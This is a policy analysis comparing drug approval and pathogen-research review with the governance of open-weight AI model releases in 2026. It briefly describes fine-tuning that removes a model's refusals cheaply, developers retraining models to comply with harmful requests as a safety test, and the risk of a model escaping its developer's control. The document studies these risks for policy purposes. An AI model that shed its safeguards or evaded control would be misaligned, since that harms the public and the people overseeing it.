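*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models at all. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports a narrower provision, that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". The narrower wording would allow the government to test an open model before publication, the only time a review could keep the weights private. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the framework's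 text.

A full exemption would be hard to justify on grounds of risk, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The best defence is that open models are less capable than the top American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note. The first model to cross the cyber threshold would therefore probably be closed, and officials would have some warning before an open one caught up.

This depends on the gap lasting long enough for defenders to use the warning. In June 2026, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* placed cheap open-weight models below the threshold "for now". A capability test would already exempt weak open models, so a separate exemption for open models would matter only for strong ones.

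### When an experiment surprises the researcher

Suppose a laboratory studies how an animal virus attaches to cells, and the virus unexpectedly becomes able to infect a new species. If reviews are triggered by a list of pathogens, the project is reviewed only if that virus is on the list. Under P3CO, review depended on what staff "reasonably anticipated" before funding, so the project would not have reached the panel if they had made an honest mistake at that stage.

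The 2026 policy also covers research that "achieves" a dangerous outcome, even if nobody expected it. The researcher must then stop work and report the result, which can prevent further experiments but comes too late to prevent the virus from being created.

Better predictions would reduce such surprises but not eliminate them. If 1,000 experiments each had a 0.5% chance of an unexpected dangerous result, every researcher could reasonably attest that such a result was highly unlikely in their own experiment, yet the chance of at least one would be over 99%, and the expected number would be five. An agency that wanted to prevent all of them would have to review or refuse all 1,000.

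The researcher also cannot check the prediction without making the virus, which is the step that creates the risk of an accident. An AI developer can train a model, test it on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and then decide whether to publish the weights. If a model trained for ordinary programming turns out to be good at breaking into computers, the developer can keep it private. The decision to publish weights resembles the 2012 review of the H5N1 manuscripts more than a grant decision, because reviewers can examine something that already exists.

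Tests can also miss capabilities. The cyber benchmark would not reveal skill in biology, and users may later get more out of a model than its testers did by using better tools or training it further. But a developer can repeat and improve the tests before releasing the weights, whereas a researcher seeking funding has to attest to a result that nobody has seen.

### A small model trained on a large one

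Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, and then 10^24 to train a small one on its outputs. The small model may have much of the large one's skill at finding software flaws, but it falls below both the 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds. If it has 8 billion parameters, the 2023 US definition would also exclude it, no matter how dangerous it is.

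The European Commission could still designate the small model, but it would have to notice it first. A capability test would identify the model directly if someone ran the test. Capability is therefore the better trigger here, but it is harder to enforce than computing power, which officials can estimate from a developer's hardware and training time without access to the model.

Thresholds based on model size will miss more of the danger as small models improve. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World in June that small models could not yet find security flaws on their own. If he was right, the thresholds were missing little of the cyber danger at that point.

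### A modified copy of an approved model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, usually with far less computing power than the original training. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the Commission's guidelines only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The guidelines use computing power to indicate such a change, and the modification must take more than a third of the operations used to train the original.

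If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the trigger for a modified version is 10^25. Someone who removes the model's refusals with 10^22 operations has used only a thousandth of the trigger amount, so the rule would not cover them, even though the modified model could be much more dangerous.

The Commission had a good reason for setting a high threshold. Many European businesses adapt existing models, and a spokesperson quoted by The Stack said those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. A lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless adaptations and still do little to stop a criminal working in private.

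Drug regulation handles this more easily because a manufacturer that changes its product has to go back to the regulator. Endo, for example, needed FDA approval for its redesigned Opana ER tablet. People who modify published weights don't need approval and may never tell anyone.

It therefore makes more sense to review the original model for what others could easily turn it into. The 2023 US definition did this by including models that could easily be modified into dangerous ones, even if the developer had added safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach when it retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. The weakness of this approach is that cheaper training methods can make a modification easy after the weights are public.

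### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best known. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could use these tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to get around screening of DNA orders.

The large computing thresholds suit these tools poorly, because they learn from specialised data and can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a chatbot. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would be a hundred times below the general threshold in the 2023 US executive order and ten times below the European one. It would have been ten times above the order's special threshold for biological models, but that threshold ended when the order was revoked. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model would probably not have covered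 it, because the definition required broad training data and many uses.

The "covered frontier model" category does not help, because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Developers can choose to be more careful, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when it restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. But a university group that builds a design tool may have no such policy, and may expect to publish the tool's weights as good scientific practice.

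Restoring the 10^23 threshold would catch more of these tools, but also many harmless ones, because computing power does not distinguish a model trained on plant genes from one trained on human viruses. The content of the training data is probably a better guide for this type of model.

### Between the biology policy and the AI policy

The 2026 biology policy exempts "purely computational" research, so scientists can build and use software to design new biological agents unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent in a laboratory.

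A federally funded researcher could therefore train a model on virus data, publish its weights and use it to design a more transmissible virus without triggering a review under the biology policy. The AI framework would not cover the model either, because it concerns cyber capabilities. The first review would come when someone applied for federal money to make the virus, and a person who did not need that money might never be reviewed.

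The exemption is partly defensible because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, it may not work, and the same tools help scientists develop drugs and vaccines. But the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms of laboratory research, so it is inconsistent to ignore equally dangerous information because a computer produced it. For now, under the policy, the White House science office will convene agencies to monitor AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists the month before in asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would add a check between the design and the laboratory, though CSET's warning suggests that design tools could make screening less effective.

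*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an earlier trigger, applied to the data used to train biological models. It sorts data into five levels, with stricter access for data more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with access logs |
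| 2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families likely to cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants with greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Researchers using data from the top two levels would work inside secure computing systems. They could bring their own code but could not take the data out, and the system would block the export of raw weights from models trained on the most hazardous data. The rules would therefore prevent open release of some biological models. They could also make other releases safer, because people who downloaded a model would have more trouble getting the data to retrain it for harm.

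Early evidence that training data matters is encouraging. Developers left certain virus data out of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both performed worse on virus-related tasks. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it regained some of the missing ability. These results support controlling the data, but they also show that leaving it out gives weak protection if anyone can download the model and find the data elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data, so data that is already public would remain available.

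They criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", and want rules objective enough that similar cases get similar treatment. Yet their draft levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They want an independent board to replace this wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Such rules would be easier to apply, but they would have the same weakness as lists. The board would have to keep revising them, and would need to lift restrictions on data about a virus during a major outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

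The proposal also assumes that data on how viruses behave contributes more to dangerous abilities than genetic sequences alone. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would need to revise their levels if this approach generalises. They call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure how a model's abilities change.

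## Who does the weighing: regulators, funders and developers

Once a trigger establishes that an experiment or a model needs a review, someone has to carry it out and have the power to act on the result. Regulators, funding agencies, outside panels and developers have all had that job, and they differ in what they can refuse and what they stand to gain from approving.

| | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides | What a refusal stops |
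|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company | The FDA | Sale in the United States |
| Pathogen grants under P3CO | The applicant and NIAID staff | NIAID, advised by an HHS panel | NIAID's funding |
| Pathogen grants under the 2026 policy | The researcher and a committee at the same institution | The funding agency, advised by a third-party body | Federal funding |
| Open-weight AI models | The developer | The developer | Publication of that developer's weights |

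The applicant supplies most of the evidence in every case. The FDA differs in that it can tell a company what a trial has to show, analyse the patient data itself, and keep the drug off the market if the results fall short. NIAID could withhold only its own money, from projects it had already judged worth funding. Under the 2026 policy, the third-party body will depend on assessments written at the institution that would receive the grant.

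An AI developer understands its model better than any outsider does and can test it earlier. But it loses customers and publicity if it waits, while other people suffer most of the harm if it releases a dangerous model.

### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

In spring 2026 the US government considered treating AI developers a little more like drug companies. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had given only a handful of partner companies access to it. In early May Kevin Hassett made his comparison with the FDA's approval of drugs.

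The government had one small office that tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reports that CAISI had completed 40 evaluations and had testing agreements with five large developers. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, CAISI had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. The institute wanted Congress to provide $50 million to $100 million a year, though even the larger sum would be modest for an agency that had to approve every frontier model.

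David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, disagreed with Hassett on the same television network. He said that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone. James Görgen, a Brazilian policy official writing for Tech Policy Press, cites reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played down Hassett's comments inside the administration.

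The draft order that followed was far weaker than drug approval. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, after Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had each spoken to him. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Sacks had reportedly worried that officials might one day make the voluntary reviews compulsory.

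Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the abandoned draft, but the period of early access fell from 90 days to a maximum of 30. According to the text in the Federal Register, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to require developers to get permission before publishing weights.

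The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advises clients that participating developers still control when they release a model. It adds that the voluntary terms may appear in government contracts, which would pressure companies that sell to federal agencies.

Within weeks the government intervened anyway. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, the White House used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. After private negotiations, Fable returned by mid-July with tighter safeguards. OpenAI also delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request.

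*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño complains that the government relied on verbal evidence, that no published standard said what made a model dangerous, and that Anthropic had no formal way to appeal. Those criticisms seem fair. He also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The episode does not show this, because Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing and had received assurances that the model was safe, and this cooperation apparently did not protect it. In August, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House would share details of its framework only with selected companies.

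### The case for approval

Supporters of approval regulation rely on several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

Gain-of-function reviews and drug benefit-risk assessment both start from the claim that some harms cannot be undone, so the check has to come before release. This reasoning applies better to open weights than to the models Hassett had in mind. Anthropic could shut down Fable because it had kept the weights.

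They also hold that a developer should not judge its own product. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2023 that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe, as makers of drugs and high-risk medical devices do. The scarcity of published safety results for Chinese models supports the premise. It is less clear that the regulator has to make the decision, since requiring developers to publish test results would also reduce secrecy.

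Another premise is that control over market entry produces evidence. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, attributes much of the FDA's influence to this. Companies pay for large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and doctors learn things about the drug that nobody would otherwise have paid to find out. A similar requirement would give AI developers a reason to measure the benefits they now only list. This may be the most underrated argument for approval, because it would hold even if the regulator rarely refused anything.

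The weakest premise is that a regulator could judge the evidence it received. Carpenter and Ezell, who take the FDA comparison seriously, point to harms too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probability, risks that spread from one user to others, and the many companies that may handle a model between training and use. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval for frontier AI, describes several reforms as urgent and recommends that governments seriously pursue others before they apply approval to frontier models.

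Without that last premise, the argument still supports a body that can demand tests, publish the results and delay a release, but not one that certifies a model as safe.

### The case against approval

Sacks's objection depends on how quickly foreign developers catch up. Suppose that publishing an American model would cause 1,000 deaths a year, and that a Chinese company will publish an equally capable one in six months. Refusing the American release would then prevent about 500 deaths in total, rather than the 1,000 a year it would prevent if no foreign developer ever caught up.

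But the benefits that Americans lose by waiting shrink in the same proportion. If the release would do more harm than good over a year, it would also do so over six months. Foreign competition therefore makes the decision less important without changing the answer, unless the country's lead over China has a separate value, as Trump and Sacks evidently think. Sacks's alternative of strengthening computer systems also takes time, and a short delay would provide some. A 30-day review would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead.

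His forecast itself looks reasonable, since by October Moonshot saw a need to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The Cato Institute objects that officials will abuse the power. Londoño predicts that the regulated companies would capture the regulator, that politicians would use it to punish firms they dislike, and that everyone would be uncertain how they would be treated. He cites the FDA's record of politically motivated reviews. But he also credits the FDA with basing its decisions on technical grounds, following due process, and answering to Congress, and he thinks the White House's informal approach may be worse than formal approval. He wants Congress to pass a statute that sets clear limits and focuses on significant risks. His objection is therefore mainly to officials' discretion, and a law with published standards and a right of appeal would address much of it.

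Regulatory capture would still be a concern, because large companies can afford lawyers and test teams and may come to favor rules that their smaller competitors cannot meet.

Advocates of open models have the most to fear from a regulator that must approve releases. A closed developer would seek approval for a service it controls, while an open developer would have to answer for whatever other people might do with the weights. That burden is heavier, though it reflects a real difference in risk. Advocates can also argue that a regulator would refuse too often, because the public would blame it for harm from a model it approved but rarely notice the benefits lost when it refused one. Critics of the FDA have long made the same argument, pointing to patients who die waiting for a drug. The objection is stronger for AI, because an FDA reviewer has trial results showing what patients would lose,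 while an AI regulator would have only a list of possible uses.

An exemption for small developers would relieve universities and start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply by distillation.

### Aducanumab and the limits of independence

A regulator with the legal power to refuse a drug can still use that power badly. The FDA's best-known recent lapse is probably its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped its two main trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data were analyzed, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

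In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statistical reviewers had also objected. Scans showed swelling or bleeding in the brain in about four in ten patients on the high dose, mostly without serious symptoms.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through a faster route, accelerated approval, on the grounds that the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The advisers had not voted on that reasoning, and three of them resigned.

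In December 2022, an investigation by staff of two House committees found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen. Officials had analysed the trial data with the company, and the two had prepared a joint briefing document for the advisers. Some contacts went unrecorded. By the time of the review, some of the officials responsible for judging Biogen's case had spent many months helping to make it.

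One explanation is that the industry had captured the agency, helped by the drug company fees that fund most of the FDA's drug reviews. Another is that officials wanted to offer something to people with a terrible disease and no treatment that slowed it. Under the FDA's framework, reviewers should accept more uncertainty in those circumstances. Sympathy can compromise an agency's independence as easily as money can, and outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations.

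Other people could see the disagreement and act on it, which limited the damage. The advisers voted in public and the FDA released the statistical review. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving it up. Published weights would face no such second check, because they are free and no insurer has to agree to pay for them.

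The June 2026 order compares badly on this point. Görgen notes that the FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comment on its rules and whose decisions companies can challenge in court, whereas the National Security Agency (NSA) works in secret and answers mainly to the intelligence committees of Congress. If NSA experts disagreed about a model, as FDA experts did about aducanumab, outsiders would probably never know. The NSA also has its own interest in models that can break into computers, so it resembles a funder reviewing research it wants, the arrangement Gerald Parker criticised at NIH.

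### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the accord

Most existing outside checks leave the release decision with the developer. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers still do not need its permission to release a model.

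In the United States, the states were the first to regulate AI developers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois center on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie. Illinois will go further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent body from 2028. California has since passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

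The accord of that title dates from 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
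4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, names no auditors and sets no standard for what they should test.

An audit is also narrower than a drug review. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended. A company could pass even if its policy allowed it to publish a dangerous model, as long as it followed that policy. Audits are still useful because they would catch a developer that skipped its own tests, but nobody in the four layers has to assess whether the benefits of a release outweigh its risks.

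Embedded evaluators could come closer to the FDA's role. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company can examine a model before anyone decides whether to release it, which a yearly auditor may not be able to do. But these evaluators work there at the company's invitation, which FDA inspectors don't need.

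The administration has been moving slowly from what Trump calls "self-policing" towards some supervision. In October he created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton and the national cyber director lead its work on the accord, and Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says developers are responsible if their products hack websites, and the task force is considering compulsory incident reports. These measures all respond to harm that has already happened, though reports of near misses could improve the next release decision, as Ritterson and Casagrande hoped they would for laboratories.

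### Proposals for a power to stop a release

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back. The proposals differ most in who would have to prove what.

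Several bills would let a developer release a model unless the government showed that it was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that its Democratic sponsor has since been rewriting it to allow stricter state laws and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, another bipartisan bill, also includes an emergency power to stop models, along with civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

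Senate negotiators from both parties were considering letting the federal government block the release of certain unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) bases this on a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources, and no bill text existed at the time.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which sets a much higher bar for halting a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The judge could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological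 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The export-control episode probably explains why Anthropic wants a judge and a written standard.

A test for near-term harm suits open weights as badly as it suited the H5N1 papers, because the weights stay available while the tools for misusing them improve. An emergency power also helps only if officials act after a developer's tests and before the upload.

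Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is one of two proposals that would put the burden on the developer. It would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It is the closer of the two to an FDA for AI, but it also covers matters unrelated to safety testing, such as union seats on boards, and does not define "AI company".

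The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and would bar anyone from modifying or fine-tuning them during the pause. Read literally, this would make it illegal for people to adapt large open-weight models they had already downloaded, even for harmless purposes. Officials would be unlikely to detect most of the people who did.

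### Weights published abroad

Chinese companies publish nearly all the strongest open models, so an American decision-maker's authority over American developers covers only a small part of the problem. The FDA deals with foreign manufacturers too, but a pill has to cross a border and a pharmacist has to dispense it, while anyone with an internet connection can download a model.

An American regulator could still forbid companies to host or use a foreign model that it had not approved, and the White House hinted at such a ban after Kimi K3. But a ban would stop beneficial users such as hospitals, while criminals would ignore it. The FDA had a milder version of this problem with opioids, because its rules for certified doctors did not restrain dealers. A ban might make sense for other reasons, such as a fear of hidden flaws in the software, but it would do little to prevent misuse.

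Funders have even less reach. The 2026 pathogen policy can keep federal money out of Chinese laboratories, which may prevent an experiment if nobody else will pay for it, but leading AI companies don't depend on American grants. The accord is not binding, and its six corporate signatories are all American.

The US government can use export controls to keep an American model from foreigners, much as the Dutch government required a licence for Fouchier's manuscript, but it cannot use them to keep a foreign model out.

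The European Commission's powers formally reach further, because the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A company with European customers has a reason to comply with an order to withdraw a model, but a company without them could ignore the order, and the weights would remain on servers outside Europe.

American rules cannot control a Chinese model before its weights are released, so that falls to the developer and its own government. DeepSeek's release policy and Moonshot's data filtering both apply before anyone can download the weights, but they are voluntary and no outside party has verified them. Beijing could make such measures compulsory, and the Jamestown Foundation has reported signs that the government is considering different levels of control for different open models.

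American rules would matter most for a model stronger than anything published elsewhere, because refusing an American release makes little difference if a similar Chinese model is already available. Only the company itself or the US government can prevent the release of an American model well ahead of every other open one, and the government currently has no law designed for that purpose.

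## Models with no defined use and no recall

A regulator that could stop a release would still need to know which uses it was judging. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular disease in particular patients, and can later narrow or withdraw that approval. The developer of an open-weight model cannot say who will use the model or for what, and cannot recall it after release.

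### What the FDA gets from an indication

Every row of the FDA's framework depends on the conditions of use on the drug's label. The seriousness of the disease determines how much harm is tolerable. The patient group determines which existing treatments count as alternatives. Trials measure an outcome that matters to those patients, and reviewers estimate the harm at the dose and duration on the label.

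Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 patient in 2,000. It also lowers the one-year death rate from one cancer from 50% to 40%, so among 2,000 cancer patients it prevents 200 deaths and causes one. The same drug relieves headaches about as well as aspirin. Reviewers could approve it for the cancer and refuse it for headaches. Without a defined use, they would have to give one answer for both.

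The indication also limits the damage from a mistake. If new evidence weakens the case for one use, the FDA can remove or narrow that use and leave the others in place, as it did when it narrowed montelukast's approval for hay fever.

### The FDA's table for an open-weight model

In this invented case, a company wants to publish a language model that is about four months behind the best closed models and slightly ahead of every other open model.

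| Row | What reviewers could write | Does the row work? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Users will include hospitals, programmers, researchers and people who want a free chatbot. | No. No single need sets the tolerable risk. |
| Current treatment options | Hosted closed models are stronger. Older open models are weaker but run anywhere. | Only for one use at a time. A hospital and a student have different alternatives. |
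| Benefit | The model scores well on general tests of coding and reasoning. | No. Nobody has compared outcomes for a defined group of users with their best alternative. |
| Risk and risk management | After retraining to remove its refusals, the model is slightly better at hacking than other open models. | Partly. Testers can compare capabilities, but the developer cannot restrict or monitor use. |

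With enough work, reviewers could solve the problems in the second and third rows by studying the main uses separately. The problem in the first row is harder because the company has to make one decision for all uses. Reviewers might conclude that hospitals need the model badly enough to justify the hacking risk and that students don't, but the company cannot publish the weights for hospitals alone.

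### Substitutes for an indication

As one substitute, developers already judge models by risk domain. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published the weights of its model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by the company and four outside organisations, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. The company also retrained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

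A risk domain gives testers a defined threat and a comparison, so it works well for the fourth row but does not help with the other three. If Inkling had added a noticeable risk, the tests could not have shown whether its benefits justified that risk.

A portfolio of expected uses can also substitute for a defined use. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to identify a model's "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses". An assessor could estimate the benefit the model adds for each use and subtract the expected harm from the total.

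For example, a million people might each save an hour a year, worth $30 million in total, and 500 hospitals might each gain $100,000, worth $50 million. If the release also causes an expected five deaths a year, valued at $10 million each, the benefit exceeds the harm by $30 million. But this result depends on what alternatives the hospitals have. If they could get four-fifths of their gain from an older open model, their added benefit falls to $10 million and the release does net harm. Adding up benefits across a portfolio of uses also lets many small conveniences outweigh deaths among people who get none of them, which the FDA avoids by judging each indication separately.

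A third approach is to judge by user group. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. This helps estimate risk, since few people can retrain a very large model. But publishing the weights makes them available to all four groups at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

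A developer could instead give the weights only to approved users. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests following the example of biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank, which vet researchers before granting access. This might work for a small group. If each recipient has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with ten recipients and 87% with 200. A single leak can make the weights public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA 1.

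The last substitute is to review each application rather than the underlying model. Reviewers can then fill in the whole benefit-risk table, because a tool that summarises hospital records, for example, has known users, alternatives and measurable results. This works for faulty products, but not for criminals who run the weights at home, because they will not submit anything for review.

### Replies from drug practice

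Defenders of the drug analogy can answer that the FDA also approves drugs knowing that people will use them in ways it has not reviewed. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease that is not on its label, a practice called off-label prescribing.

Off-label prescribing is a good argument against requiring a regulator to foresee every use. But a doctor with training and legal liability chooses the off-label use, and the patient who may benefit also bears most of the risk. With an open-weight model, the person choosing the use may be an attacker. The FDA's findings about a drug's side effects in its approved use are also often informative about other uses. The agency can attach conditions that discourage off-label use, as it did with the restricted programme for eltrombopag.

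Opioids are a closer comparison, because much of their harm comes from uses that nobody prescribed. The FDA counts foreseeable misuse against an opioid, but it can still weigh that misuse against a defined benefit, pain relief in a particular group of patients.

Platform technologies are another possible precedent. A company may use the same method of delivering genetic material into cells in several drugs, and since 2022 US law has let the FDA designate such a method as a platform technology so that the company can reuse earlier data in later applications. Every new drug still needs its own indication and evidence of effectiveness. The FDA therefore reviews the shared component once and each use separately. This precedent supports review use by use and does not provide a way to approve the component for all uses.

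The FDA may do something similar with AI models. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper's questions cover master files for foundation models, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential technical details that several device makers can then rely on.

General-purpose chatbots are the most direct test, and the FDA has relied on intended use there too. The agency has written that the foundation models behind some medical products "may not themselves be medical devices". According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's discussion paper covers a product only if it already meets the legal definition of a device. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Marty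 Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in January 2026 that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could operate without FDA regulation as long as they did not market it as medical-grade.

A developer can therefore avoid review partly by choosing what it claims about its product. Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should treat it as an unregulated device. That argument is plausible for a product with "Health" in its name, but much weaker for a general model that anyone can download, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

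The FDA also has difficulty assessing open-ended products, because testing every possible input is impractical. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic clinical conditions. A medical licence is perhaps a better analogy for a general-purpose model than a drug approval, since it covers many uses that nobody lists in advance. But once a model's weights are released, nobody can suspend every copy the way a medical board can suspend a doctor.

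Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. A company selling a device built on an open-weight model could agree to this, but the developer that published the weights has no monitoring to offer. The company might even find monitoring easier than with a closed model, because it can keep using the same version, whereas a closed provider may change the model while the device is in use.

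### What remains possible after the decision

The precedents differ most in what a decision-maker can do on discovering a mistake.

| Decision | What remains possible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a drug | Stop new supply | Patients who benefit lose it too |
| Restrict a drug's distribution | Tighten or relax the conditions | Illegal supply escapes them |
| Redact a paper | Publish the rest later | Legitimate users need another way to get it |
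| Host a model | Monitor users, correct the model, end access | Attackers can disguise their requests |
| Host a model and let users retrain it | The same | Users can weaken its safeguards further |
| Release in stages | Stop before the next stage | Control ends when the weights are public |
| Publish weights | Warn people, offer a better version, ask hosts to delete copies | Existing copies keep working |

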